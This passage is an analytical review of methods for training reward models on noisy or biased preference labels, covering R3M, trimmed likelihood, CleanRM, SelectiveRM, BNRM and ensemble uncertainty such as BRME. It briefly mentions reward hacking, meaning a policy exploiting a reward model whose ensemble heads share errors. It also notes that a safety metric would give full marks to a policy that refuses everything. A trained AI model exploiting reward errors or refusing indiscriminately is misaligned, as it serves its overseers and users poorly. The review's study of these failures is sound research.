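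With all corrections at zero, R3M reduces to ordinary maximum likelihood with bounded scores. The theorem's inequality may well hold, but it then holds for that ordinary method, so it doesn't show that the outlier model has any advantage. It also doesn't show that R3M can find the outliers, because setting every estimated correction to zero gives a mean squared error of at most sC²/n in the corrections, which the theorem's bound allows.

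The conference version and the longer preprint state the same theorem with the same λ. The value is deliberate, because the proof needs the penalty to be at least as steep as the likelihood in every δ, which λ = 1/n guarantees. A smaller λ would switch the corrections on, but the theorem's conclusion doesn't hold for every smaller λ. For example, with λ = 0.1 in the algorithm's units and perfectly clean labels, the estimated margin for the 55% preference above converges to 2.42 when the true margin is 0.20, and more data doesn't reduce the error. The case for R3M therefore depends on its experiments.

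### Robot control

Bukharin and colleagues trained reward models for three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper. The simulator provides a true reward for each, so the researchers could generate preference labels automatically and corrupt them in controlled ways. The reward model was a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Training alternated for 2 million simulation steps between improving the policy on the learned reward and refitting the reward to new comparisons. The researchers averaged returns over ten random seeds and divided them by the return from training on the true reward, so a score of 1 means the learned reward worked as well as the true one.

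They corrupted the labels in three ways, each at three levels:

- Stochastic noise draws each label with probability σ(gap/τ), where the gap is the difference in true reward and τ is 1, 2 or 3.
- Myopic noise compares clips of 16 steps but gives recent steps more weight. At the strongest level, the last step alone carries 70% of the weight.
- Irrational noise reverses the clearest comparisons in each batch, either 4, 8 or 16 out of 64.

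The researchers report that R3M had the higher average return in 26 of the 27 combinations, although the spreads across seeds overlapped in some. On Ant with τ = 2, for example, the ordinary loss reached 0.67 and R3M reached 0.85. The exception was HalfCheetah with the lowest level of irrational noise, where 6.25% of the labels were reversed.

The Ant result is hard to attribute to the handling of outliers. A temperature of 2 only halves the scores, so the ordinary loss is correct for these data and no pair needs a correction. At τ = 1 the scores are unchanged, and R3M still did better on all three robots. The chosen λ for Ant at τ = 2 was 0.1, which flags every pair with a margin below 2.20, so the corrections were probably far from sparse. Both losses used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data in that comparison, which suggests that the cap on pair weights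 made the difference. Perhaps more even weights make a small network easier to train on limited data.

Tuning may also account for part of R3M's lead. The researchers tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for both methods, but they also chose among nine values of λ for R3M. They selected the settings with the highest return, which a developer can't do without knowing the true reward. If they selected on the same ten seeds they report, having more settings to try would raise R3M's average even if the cap had no effect. However, in a sensitivity test under the mildest myopic noise, values of λ near the chosen one also beat the ordinary loss.

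Under myopic noise, the lowest chosen λ went with the mildest corruption on all three robots. It was 0.3 for HalfCheetah and 0.1 for Ant and Hopper, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 at the two stronger levels. An outlier model would instead predict a lower λ under more corruption, so that more pairs get a correction.

Irrational noise is closest to what R3M assumes, since it produces a limited number of labels that clearly contradict the true reward. At the highest noise level, with a quarter of the labels reversed, both methods failed on HalfCheetah, where the ordinary loss reached 0.09 and R3M reached 0.21. The paper describes this noise as sublinear because it reverses 64^(2/3), or 16, labels per batch. But the batch size is fixed, so the corrupted share stays at 25% however large the dataset grows.

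A rough calculation suggests why a cap can't fix this case. If the true reward differences between clips follow a normal distribution around zero, the clearest quarter of the pairs accounts for about 52% of the total gap. In a reward model that is a weighted sum of features, a pair with a larger gap moves the feature weights further in the true direction. Reversing the clearest quarter therefore cancels the entire signal when all pairs count equally, and a cap only makes them count more equally. The calculation is only indicative, because a neural network is more flexible than this model. Still, the result fits the expectation that flips on clear pairs do the most damage, whereas Wu's result for language reward models does not.

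Bukharin and colleagues also tested whether the corrections identify bad labels, using one level of each kind of noise. Pairs with a positive δ were mislabeled much more often than pairs with δ at zero. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a positive δ only means that the margin is below the threshold, and any reward model that has learned something useful will have more wrong labels among its lowest-margin pairs. Comparing the positive-δ pairs with the lowest-margin pairs of an ordinary reward model would show whether R3M finds bad labels better.

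### Language models

For language, Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on two public datasets with human labels, HH-RLHF for dialogue and a set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They added no errors in the main test because they assumed both datasets already contained some. Each trained model answered 800 held-out prompts, and Claude 3 Sonnet, acting as judge, compared its answers with those of the model before preference training. An answer counted as a win only if the judge preferred it in both orders of presentation.

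The preprint reports a single run per method. R3M-DPO won 64.13% of comparisons on dialogue, compared with 59.88% for DPO, and 62.13% on summarisation, compared with 57.71%. The conference version repeats the test with three seeds:

| Method | Dialogue, one run | Dialogue, three seeds | Summaries, one run | Summaries, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.88 | 57.2 ± 3.93 | 57.71 | 59.95 ± 1.01 |
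| Data filtering | 55.13 | 53.33 ± 0.72 | 62.63 | 63.20 ± 0.69 |
| SLiC-HF | 62.25 | 62.58 ± 1.46 | 58.38 | 59.5 ± 0.45 |
| R3M-DPO | 64.13 | 63.5 ± 3.23 | 62.13 | 62.29 ± 0.19 |

With 800 prompts, sampling error alone is about 1.7 percentage points per win rate, so four-point gaps between single runs are weak evidence at best. Over three seeds, the ranges for R3M-DPO and DPO overlap on dialogue but are clearly separate on summarisation. The paper calls these ranges confidence intervals without giving their level, and still states in its checklist that the language tasks used only one seed.

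The advantage over DPO on summarisation looks real, but a simpler method, data filtering, did at least as well there. It trains a DPO model, discards the pairs whose margin is below a set value, and trains a second model on the rest. It reached 63.20% but required twice as much training. On dialogue, it did worse than plain DPO.

SLiC-HF isn't designed for corrupted labels, but it came within a point of R3M-DPO on dialogue. Its hinge loss may help explain this. The loss gives the same weight to every pair below a threshold and none to pairs above it, which is a cruder version of R3M's flattened weights. However, it didn't help on summarisation.

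R3M-DPO gave a positive δ to 1.2% of the dialogue pairs and 10.8% of the summarisation pairs. Bukharin and colleagues take this to suggest that both datasets contain noisy labels, and that the summarisation data may contain more. But the flagged share depends on λ and on how far training has spread the margins, and R3M-DPO would flag some pairs even in clean data. Nor does the flagged share estimate how many labels people would dispute, since Wu's participants disagreed with the published HH-RLHF labels at a far higher rate.

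The 1.2% flagged share also makes the dialogue result hard to explain. The dialogue experiments tried only λ values of 0.75, 0.8 and 0.85, so the cap removed at most a quarter of a flagged pair's weight. Averaged over all pairs, that is a reduction of at most 0.003, when every pair in DPO starts with a weight of 0.5. The cap changes nothing at the very start of training, because 0.5 is below all three values. Unless the flagged share was much higher at some point during training, R3M-DPO was almost the same procedure as DPO on this dataset, and a difference of four to six points is probably due more to chance or tuning than to the cap. On summarisation, λ could be as low as 0.65 and more pairs were flagged, so the average reduction could be up to 0.038. An effect is more plausible there, and the three-seed results also suggest one.

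Claude 3 agreed with the recorded label less often on flagged pairs than on the others. As with the robots, the same would be true of low-margin pairs in any reasonably accurate model. The comparison also measures agreement with a language model's judgement, and the disagreements may include honest minority preferences.

The researchers also flipped 10% and 20% of the training labels at random, and R3M-DPO scored higher than DPO each time. The score is the share of wins minus the share of losses, plus 1. On dialogue, the plotted scores lie within a range of about 0.05, roughly twice the sampling error of a single score, so the differences between the methods could be due to chance. These scores presumably come from the earlier single runs, because the plot's scale starts at 1.49, while the conference version's table gives DPO a score of 1.356 without any flips. On summarisation, the gap between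 the methods widened once labels were flipped, which is better evidence that R3M-DPO tolerates random errors.

An independent comparison of R3M with other denoising methods on current reward models would be useful. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) tests its own method, SelectiveRM, on three preference datasets with flipped labels, but R3M isn't among the 14 other denoising methods it lists as baselines.

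## Removing, correcting and checking labels during reward training

R3M limits the influence of labels that contradict the model, while trimmed maximum likelihood leaves them out of the fit. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2024) uses trimmed maximum likelihood to learn a reward from data that an attacker has altered.

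### Choosing the reward and the data together

The developer first decides what share ε of the N preference pairs to discard. Training then looks for the reward parameters θ and the set K of (1−ε)N pairs that fit each other best:

maximise, over θ and K, the sum of log P_θ(recorded label) for the pairs in K

Trying every set is out of the question. With 100 pairs and ε at 10%, there are already about 17 trillion. Mandal and colleagues therefore alternate between two steps:

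1. Compute the probability of each recorded label under the current reward, and keep the (1−ε)N pairs with the highest probabilities.
2. Refit the reward to those pairs.

The procedure stops when a round improves the fit by less than ε². Neither step can make the fit worse, so the procedure settles, though not always on the best combination. All parameters start at zero, which gives every label a probability of 0.5, so the first set of labels it keeps is arbitrary.

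The attacker in this setting sees the whole dataset and then changes up to εN entries in any way, including reversing labels and altering the features that describe the answers. Altered features could mislead the alternating procedure, so Mandal and colleagues first rescale the features with a robust estimate of their spread and filter out extreme points. The developer has to supply ε.

The guarantee bounds how far the trained policy's true expected reward falls short of a target policy's. How fast that bound shrinks as ε falls depends on what the preference data cover:

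| What the data cover | Bound grows with | Bound after cutting ε from 4% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Every direction in which answers can differ | almost ε | about a quarter |
| The directions in which the target policy's answers differ from those in the data | ε^(1/4) | about 71% |
| The same, plus the target policy's average features | √ε | half |

Coverage matters because an attacker can concentrate on directions the data barely cover and reverse every label there, leaving no uncorrupted labels for trimming to keep. The strongest guarantee therefore requires coverage in every direction to exceed a fixed multiple of ε.

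If the share of corrupted data stays constant, these bounds don't go to zero as the dataset grows. They also assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features. Mandal and colleagues ran only preliminary simulations in a grid world and left fine-tuning language models to future work.

### How trimming discards a correct label

Suppose a dataset has five correctly labeled pairs, each with a detailed answer and a brief one. In four, the user asked for an explanation and the annotator preferred the detailed answer. In the fifth, the user asked for a yes or no and the annotator preferred the brief one.

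The reward model has a weight a for detail and a weight b for brevity when the user asks for it. The margin is a for the first four pairs and b − a for the fifth. As in Mandal and colleagues' procedure, the weights have a size limit, here a² + b² ≤ 9. An ordinary fit to all five pairs gives an a of about 1.77 and a b of about 2.42, and ranks every pair correctly.

With ε at 20%, one pair has to go:

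| | Margin, ordinary fit | Probability of label | Margin after trimming | Probability of label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs 1 to 4 | 1.77 | 0.85 | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| Pair 5 | 0.66 | 0.66 | −3.00 | 0.05 |

The fifth label has the lowest probability, so trimming drops it. No remaining pair tests brevity, so the refit puts all the available weight on detail and reverses the order of the fifth pair. The fifth label now looks like an obvious error, so the next round drops it again. The procedure reaches this same result whichever pair it leaves out first.

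Dropping the fifth label would have been right if it had been a misclick on an ordinary request for an explanation. But trimming always removes its quota of labels, even from data without errors, where it can delete honest minority votes.

### Two worlds with the same labels

Whole patterns of labels can be as ambiguous as the fifth pair. Let q be an answer's quality and ℓ its length, and imagine two worlds. In the first, people value both quality and length, and annotators report this faithfully. In the second, people value only quality, but annotators are biased towards length. In both worlds,

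P(answer 1 preferred) = σ((q₁ − q₂) + c(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂))

where c is the value of length in the first world and the strength of the bias in the second. If two answers are equally good and the length term is 1, annotators choose the longer one 73% of the time in either world.

Every possible dataset is therefore as likely in one world as in the other. Whatever loss a developer uses, training on the same dataset gives the same reward model in both worlds. That model should reward length in the first world and ignore it in the second, so it is wrong in at least one of them. Collecting more labels only gives a more precise estimate of the 73%. To tell the worlds apart, a developer needs information beyond these labels, such as a few judgements from people known to be free of the bias, or an assumption about what people value.

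Random flips are easier to detect because they can make the log-odds of different comparisons inconsistent. Suppose A's true score is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's. Without flips, the recorded log-odds for A against C are 2, the sum of the log-odds for the other two comparisons. With 20% flips, those two comparisons have log-odds of 0.57 each, which add up to 1.14, but the log-odds for A against C are 0.99. A developer who trusts the Bradley–Terry model can estimate the flip rate from this mismatch. But people whose true choices don't follow that model would also produce a mismatch, so the estimate is reliable only if the model holds. This check can't detect length bias, because quality plus a bonus for length is itself a valid score and its log-odds add up exactly.

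Three methods from 2026 each supply some of the missing information. One uses trusted labels, another assumes that similar answers should get similar scores, and the third assumes that preferences depend on only a few factors.

### A few trusted labels

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, study labels that call a single answer good or bad, such as a click on "like". Each answer x has its own error rates: μ(x) is the chance that a good answer gets a bad label, and ν(x) the chance that a bad answer gets a good one. Then

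P(recorded as good) = (1 − μ − ν) · P(truly good) + ν

The labels give only the left-hand side, and the right-hand side has three unknowns. Pan and colleagues therefore assume that the developer has a small set of clean labels, for instance from an expert audit.

A small network on top of a language model guesses μ and ν for each answer. CleanRM uses these guesses to convert a recorded label r, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, into a corrected one:

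corrected label = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

If both rates are 0.2, a label of 1 becomes 1.33 and a label of 0 becomes −0.33. A truly good answer gets 1.33 with probability 0.8 and −0.33 with probability 0.2, so its label averages exactly 1.

CleanRM then compares the corrected labels with the clean ones using optimal transport, which measures how far apart two collections are by matching their members so that the total distance between matches is as small as possible. The distance between two examples is larger if their labels differ or if their texts are far apart in the language model's internal representation. Training adjusts the guessed error rates to reduce the total distance.

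Finally, CleanRM trains the reward model on a corrected loss. If an estimated 20% of good answers are labelled bad and 20% of bad answers are labelled good, the corrected loss for an answer labelled good is 1.33 times the ordinary loss for "good" minus 0.33 times the ordinary loss for "bad". On average, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true label, provided the estimated rates are right.

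The proof that the estimated error rates will be correct is less convincing. It assumes that the distribution of corrected labels comes to match that of clean labels. But clean labels are always 0 or 1, while corrected labels take values like 1.33 and −0.33 unless the estimated error rates are zero. When the data contains real errors, the individual labels therefore can't match, even if the averages do. This leaves the evidence for the method mainly experimental.

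Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety ratings, after converting the numerical ratings to good or bad. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest, with a different flip probability for each answer. They compared CleanRM with ordinary training and 20 other denoising methods. The strongest of those 20 was TrainRef, which also uses clean labels. The table gives R² on clean test data, where 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value is worse.

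| Method | Clean labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| SelectiveRM | no | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef | yes | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all answers | yes | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM | yes | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Much of the gain comes from letting the error rate vary between answers. However, the simulation favours this design because a reward model generated the flip probabilities, which a similar network should learn fairly easily. CleanRM also did not have the lowest mean absolute error on any of the three datasets.

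A further test varied the average flip rate from 5% to 20% and cut the clean set to a fifth of its size, about 1% of the training data. Even with the most flips and the fewest clean labels, R² stayed above 0.47 on UltraFeedback and 0.80 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

The comparison lacks one simple baseline, a reward model trained only on the clean 5%. All the methods add only a small network on top of a language model already trained as a reward model. A few thousand clean labels might be enough to fit that network well. Without this baseline, it is hard to say how much the noisy 95% contributed.

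Pan and colleagues also used the reward models to train two policies, and had an AI judge score the policies' replies to prompts designed to elicit harmful content. For Qwen3-8B, the share of safe replies on HarmBench was 66.5% with ordinary reward training, 74.9% with TrainRef and 79.4% with CleanRM. The judge counts every refusal as safe, so a policy that refused every prompt would score 100%.

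The clean labels in these experiments are original labels that the researchers left unchanged. If the annotators or AI model that produced them favoured long answers, the clean set and the test set both contain that bias, and CleanRM would score higher by learning it more accurately. The method can distinguish biased labels from accurate ones only if the trusted labels come from people who don't share the bias.

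### Agreement among similar answers

SelectiveRM, the method from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, needs no clean labels. It instead assumes that answers with similar content should get similar scores, so a label is suspect if it conflicts with the scores of similar answers.

For each batch, SelectiveRM matches recorded labels to the model's predictions. The mismatch in each pair is the distance between the two answers in a fixed representation, plus the disagreement between the recorded label and the predicted score. The matching has to cover only a share κ of the batch, so the labels with the largest mismatch stay unmatched and don't affect that training step. The researchers set κ to one minus the error rate that Cleanlab, a program for finding label errors, estimates for the dataset.

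This resembles trimming, except that the model's scores for nearby answers can also support a recorded label, which helps with common kinds of answer. An isolated answer has no near neighbours, so its best match is the model's prediction for that same answer, which gives the ordinary loss. This method would therefore be just as likely as trimming to remove the yes-or-no request in the example above.

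The researchers flipped 20% of the labels in the same three datasets and compared SelectiveRM with ordinary training and 15 other denoising methods:

| | Ordinary training | Best other method (ILDE) | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.087 | 0.275 | 0.308 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.395 | 0.456 | 0.461 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.642 | 0.752 | 0.772 |

These are again R² values. SelectiveRM clearly outperforms ordinary training, but on UltraFeedback it leads ILDE by only 0.005. As the share of flipped labels rose from 5% to 20%, SelectiveRM's R² fell from 0.376 to 0.308 on HelpSteer and by less than 0.02 on the other two datasets. Removing the distance between answers from the matching cost lowered R² on HelpSteer at 20% flips from 0.308 to 0.279, so most of the benefit came from dropping labels and a smaller part from using neighbouring answers.

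SelectiveRM improved the trained policies only slightly. Qwen2.5-7B replied safely to 74.5% of 2,000 HarmBench prompts with SelectiveRM and 72.7% with ordinary reward training. Sampling error alone is about one percentage point for each figure.

The researchers prove an upper bound on the reward model's error and present it as tighter than the bound for full matching. But the bound applies to the examples that SelectiveRM keeps, so it doesn't rule out large errors on the ones the method discards. They also acknowledge that the method may fail when the noise resembles the regular patterns of correct labels. Length bias is one such case, because biased labels on similar answers are consistent with one another.

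CleanRM and SelectiveRM score single answers. A preference pair records only which of two answers won, so neither method applies directly to the Bradley–Terry loss. Pan and colleagues leave the extension to preference pairs for future work.

### Rewards built from a few factors

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model called BNRM on preference pairs. An ordinary reward model adds up thousands of internal features, each with a positive or negative weight. BNRM instead describes each answer by a list of non-negative factors θ and gives each factor a non-negative weight Φ that is the same for all answers. The reward is the weighted sum θᵀΦ.

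BNRM represents each factor and weight with a probability distribution. Training fits the rewards to the recorded labels under the Bradley–Terry model while keeping these distributions close to a prior that favours values near zero. This should leave most factors inactive for any given answer and shrink many weights to almost zero, which is intended to reduce the weight given to misleading cues. BNRM doesn't estimate a flip rate or discard any pairs.

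Duan and colleagues added 10% to 40% label noise to a set of 40,000 training pairs and compared BNRM with a plain Bradley–Terry model, both based on Gemma-2B-it. At 40% noise, BNRM improved on the plain model by up to 16.7% and roughly matched plain models trained with 10% to 20% noise.

Much of this lead may have little to do with noise, because BNRM was already ahead with no added flips. It led by 5.4 percentage points on held-out pairs and by 13.3 on HHH-Alignment, a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A better model will usually stay better when the same flips are added for both. The noise test also didn't include any methods designed for bad labels, so it can't show whether sparsity works better than trimming or a cap on pair weights.

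In the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, the worse answer in each pair is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and reward there was 0.488 for the plain model and 0.123 for BNRM, which suggests that the prior suppresses some superficial cues. However, nearly all of BNRM's 3.1-point gain in overall RM-Bench accuracy came from safety questions, where it gained 11.4 points. Its gains in chat, maths and code averaged less than half a point.

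The test also assumes an answer to the identification problem. Longer answers in this subset are worse by construction, so a model is right to ignore length. If people did value length, the same low correlation would be a fault. Sparsity only favours explanations with few factors, and a strong length bias across the whole dataset could easily be one of them.

### Cleaning the data first

A developer can also try to remove bad labels before training starts. Bukharin and colleagues' simple data filter helped on summaries but not on dialogue, and it doubled the amount of training.

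Automatic flagging is cheap, but its output needs care. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* reports the share of labels that Cleanlab flagged in five public datasets:

| Dataset | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The researchers take the high figures as a sign of severe corruption, but for HH-RLHF they may instead reflect how the analysis treated the data. The dataset has 160,800 training pairs, exactly half the number of samples in the table, so the analysis apparently treated each answer as a separate example labelled "chosen" or "rejected". When a good answer loses to a better one, its "rejected" label then looks like a mistake. Deleting everything that Cleanlab flagged would remove many labels that are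 correct as comparisons.

Flagging can also miss errors that follow a consistent rule. The UltraFeedback scoring bug that Wu cites affected the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples, yet Cleanlab flagged only 6% of the dataset's labels. The two figures may refer to different versions of the data. Still, a check for labels that differ from those of similar examples is unlikely to catch a bug that affects similar answers in the same way.

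Human checking can catch such errors but costs much more. For a dataset the size of UltraFeedback, the clean 5% that CleanRM uses would be about 4,900 labels, and checking everything would take 20 times as many. The methods that change only the loss need no new labels, though some need more computation. SelectiveRM compares every recorded label in a batch with every prediction, which makes about 262,000 pairs for a batch of 512, and trimming refits the reward in each round. Developers must repeat this computation for every new reward model, but they can reuse a cleaned dataset for many models and let other people inspect it.

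A new loss or architecture may also help less when the data is better. In Duan and colleagues' experiments, BNRM raised the 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench from 64.5% to 72.5% with 40,000 pairs from their main training set. With an 8-billion-parameter model and Skywork-Preference-v0.2, which they describe as higher in quality, accuracy rose only from 93.1% to 93.6%. But the larger model also started from a much higher accuracy, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference is due to cleaner labels.

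## Estimating reward uncertainty with several heads

A developer who can't check every label may still want to know which reward scores to trust. Uncertainty-aware reward models therefore add a second number meant to show how reliable each score is. Most get this number by scoring each answer with several models or heads (small output layers on top of a language model's network) that differ in some of their parameters, then measuring how much the scores vary.

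### Separate models, shared networks and adapters

The most direct design trains several complete reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five on the same full dataset, because training on less data gives a higher validation loss. They changed only the random seed, which sets the head's starting weights and the order of the training pairs. They measured uncertainty as the variance of the five scores. All five models were therefore trained on the same wrong labels, which made up 25% of the data in some experiments.

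If the network has M parameters and a linear head has L, k separate models need k(M + L) parameters. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, compared this design with two that need fewer parameters. In the first, k linear heads share one network, which takes M + kL parameters. A linear head for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model has only 4,096 parameters, so extra heads add almost nothing to the total. But all the heads use the same internal features, which limits how much they can differ.

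The other design gives each head its own LoRA adapter. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves a weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with rank 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. If an adapter has A parameters, the ensemble has M + kL + kA parameters. A rank-16 adapter covering every layer matrix of the Llama model has about 40 million parameters, so three add less than 2% to the model's size. This design saves memory more than computation, because each adapter changes the internal features and so needs its own pass through the network.

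Zhang and colleagues found that adapters alone worked poorly on a network that had never learned to predict rewards, so they first trained the whole network with several heads on one preference dataset, then trained the adapters and heads on a second. With three members per ensemble, policies trained on the average score reached 4.35 ± 0.12 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, using the adapter ensemble, 4.20 ± 0.10 using shared heads, and 4.16 ± 0.14 using separate models. The last figure is puzzling because the paper also reports that the researchers couldn't run this kind of policy training with separate models. The differences are small, and training on average scores can't show which design estimates uncertainty best. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the average made no significant difference.

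Heads on a shared network can indicate uncertainty only if something in their training makes their scores differ. If the network is frozen and the heads are linear, the ordinary loss with a small penalty on the weights has exactly one minimum, so heads that reach it on the same pairs are identical, whatever their random starting weights. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, uses small neural networks as heads and penalises each one for moving away from its own random starting weights. When the data contain many relevant comparisons, the labels outweigh this penalty and the heads give similar scores. If there are no relevant comparisons, as when a model trained on English data scores Korean answers, the heads stay near their different starting points and their scores diverge, so the spread of scores gives a rough estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

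### A Bayesian last layer

A single linear head can also provide an uncertainty estimate. Let z be the list of features that the network computes for an answer, and θ the head's weights, so that the reward is θᵀz. After ordinary training has found the best weights, the developer can use the Laplace approximation to estimate which other weights would fit the labels nearly as well. The approximation is a normal distribution centred on the best weights, and it is narrower when the loss curves more sharply there.

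The curvature is a matrix,

H = λI + Σ σ(m)σ(−m) · ddᵀ

where λ is the strength of a prior that keeps the weights small, I is the identity matrix, and d is the difference between the features of the two answers in a pair. The uncertainty of an answer's reward is √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

Suppose λ is 1, and each of 100 pairs differs by one unit in the first of two features and not at all in the second. If σ(m)σ(−m) is 0.2 for each pair, H is 21 for the first feature and 1 for the second. One unit of the first feature then contributes a standard deviation of 0.22, and one unit of the second contributes 1.

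*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies this to a finished reward model, whose head has only about 512 parameters, without changing how the model is trained. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) also describes limiting uncertainty to the last layer as a good balance between computation and accuracy. Laplace-LoRA, which *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) discusses, extends the approximation to the adapters. A last-layer method treats the features as fixed, so its uncertainty will be low if the network gives a strange answer the features of a familiar one.

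The labels affect H only through the fitted margins, so random flips can lower the reported uncertainty. With 20% random flips, the pair with a true margin of 2.94 has a fitted margin of 1.21, and σ(m)σ(−m) rises from 0.048 to 0.177. If many such pairs determine H, the reported standard deviation falls to about half. The margin falls further, to 41%, so the standard deviation grows relative to the margin, but a reader who looked only at the raw standard deviation would conclude that the flips had made the model more certain. *RewardUQ* leaves out the factor σ(m)σ(−m) to save computation. H then doesn't depend on the labels at all, so reversing every label in the dataset would leave this uncertainty estimate unchanged.

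### Heads that predict their own spread

A head can also output a mean μ and a standard deviation s. The reward is then modelled as a random draw from the normal distribution they define. As *RewardUQ* describes, the difference between two rewards in the Bradley–Terry model is then random, so the preference probability is σ averaged over the possible differences, which moves it towards one half. If one answer leads by 3 on average and s is 2 for both answers, the probability falls from 95% to 82%.

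In principle, s can represent noise or disagreement in the labels, which is aleatoric uncertainty. But an ordinary model with a lead of 1.49 also predicts 82%. No number of votes on this one pair can distinguish a large lead with a large s from a smaller lead with s = 0, so only fitting many pairs jointly could separate them. *RewardUQ* uses the plain Bradley–Terry model, where σ already accounts for the randomness of the labels and the only uncertainty left in the reward is epistemic.

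BNRM, the sparse model from Duan and colleagues, represents aleatoric uncertainty with distributions over factors and epistemic uncertainty with distributions over weights.

| Design | Uncertainty number | Parameters | Network passes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| k separate models | spread of k scores | k(M + L) | k |
| k heads on a shared network | spread of k scores | M + kL | 1 |
| k adapters with heads | spread of k scores | M + kL + kA | k |
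| Bayesian last layer | √(zᵀH⁻¹z) | M + L, plus an L × L matrix | 1 |
| k heads with mean and spread | s, or spread of k means | M + 2kL | 1 |

### Why the scores need centring

Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences between scores, because adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged. Suppose one head scores two answers 3 and 1, and another scores them 7 and 5. Both have a margin of 2 and predict that the first answer wins 88% of the time, even though their scores differ by 4 on each answer.

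If the spread is calculated from the raw scores, this difference counts as uncertainty, and the standard deviation is 2.83 for each answer. For its ensemble of heads, *RewardUQ* sets bounds by adding and subtracting two standard deviations. With these two heads, the margin could then lie anywhere between −9.3 and 13.3, and the preference probability between almost 0 and almost 1. A rule that takes the lowest score from any head would always use the first head.

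In a preliminary test, Yan and colleagues found that reward models built on five language models had average scores ranging from −0.98 to 6.70. They put the scores on a common scale by subtracting each model's average and dividing by its standard deviation.

Subtracting one average per model may not be enough, because both answers in a preference pair share a prompt. A head can therefore add 5 points to every answer to a maths question without changing any comparison. *RewardUQ* instead adds a penalty on (r₁ + r₂)² for each training pair, which pulls the two scores towards opposite values. Both heads in the example would move towards 1 and −1, and the false disagreement would disappear. The paper calls this a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. When the aim is only to compare two known answers, the spread of the margins avoids the problem because the added points cancel.

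### How BRME trains its five heads

Yan and colleagues' Bayesian Reward Model Ensembles (BRME) combine a shared network with heads that output a mean and a standard deviation. Training has two stages:

1. The researchers train an ordinary reward model with one head on the Bradley–Terry loss. For each pair it gives a probability p that the answer recorded as preferred is better.
2. They train five new heads on a shared network, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A random split assigns each pair to one head, so each head learns from 20% of the data.

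The second stage replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with the squared distance between a sampled reward and a numerical target. The target is α(p − ½) for the answer recorded as preferred and −α(p − ½) for the other, where α is a scaling constant. The head samples each answer's reward as μ + a·s, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution.

With α at 10, a pair with p = 0.95 has targets of 4.5 and −4.5, and a pair with p = 0.5 has targets of zero. The two targets add up to zero, so the heads come out centred and on the same scale. However, large leads get similar targets. A lead of 3 in the first-stage model gives a target of 4.5, and a lead of 6 gives only 5.0.

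At prediction time, all five heads score the answer. The nominal reward is the mean from the head with the smallest s. Policy training combines this reward with a worst case over the heads.

The recorded label doesn't affect the second stage. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers changes p to 1 − p, so each answer keeps the same target. The five heads are trained to copy the first-stage model, so any errors it learned from corrupted data affect all of them. With 20% random flips, the pair with a true probability of 0.95 has a first-stage probability of 0.77, and its targets shrink from ±4.5 to ±2.7 in every head. If the first-stage model has learned that people choose the longer of two equally good answers 73% of the time, the longer answer gets a target of 2.3, whichever head is trained on it.

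Splitting the data five ways therefore gives the heads less independence than it might seem to. Five heads trained directly on separate fifths of the labels would at least have different random flips in their training data, although a systematic bias would still affect all five. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't fully prevent a policy from exploiting the reward when all the heads make similar errors.

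### Does BRME's standard deviation show confidence?

The paper claims that s reflects how confident a head is in its score, and the choice of the nominal reward depends on this. To test the claim, take the average of the squared loss over the random draw a. Since a has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the expected loss for an answer with target t is

E[(μ + as − t)²] = (μ − t)² + s²

The two terms are separate. The best μ is the target, and the best s is zero for every answer, however noisy the labels or wrong the mean. Yan and colleagues calculate the same gradient, find that it always pushes s down, and interpret the fall in s as growing confidence. But the gradient depends only on s, so a head reduces s whether it scores the answer well or badly.

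Training stops before s reaches zero everywhere, so some variation remains. A shared network probably reduces s faster for common kinds of answers, so a larger s could be a rough sign that an answer is unusual. That signal would depend on the starting weights and fade with longer training, and it would contain no information about label noise. The head with the smallest s may simply be the one whose s happened to start lower or fall faster.

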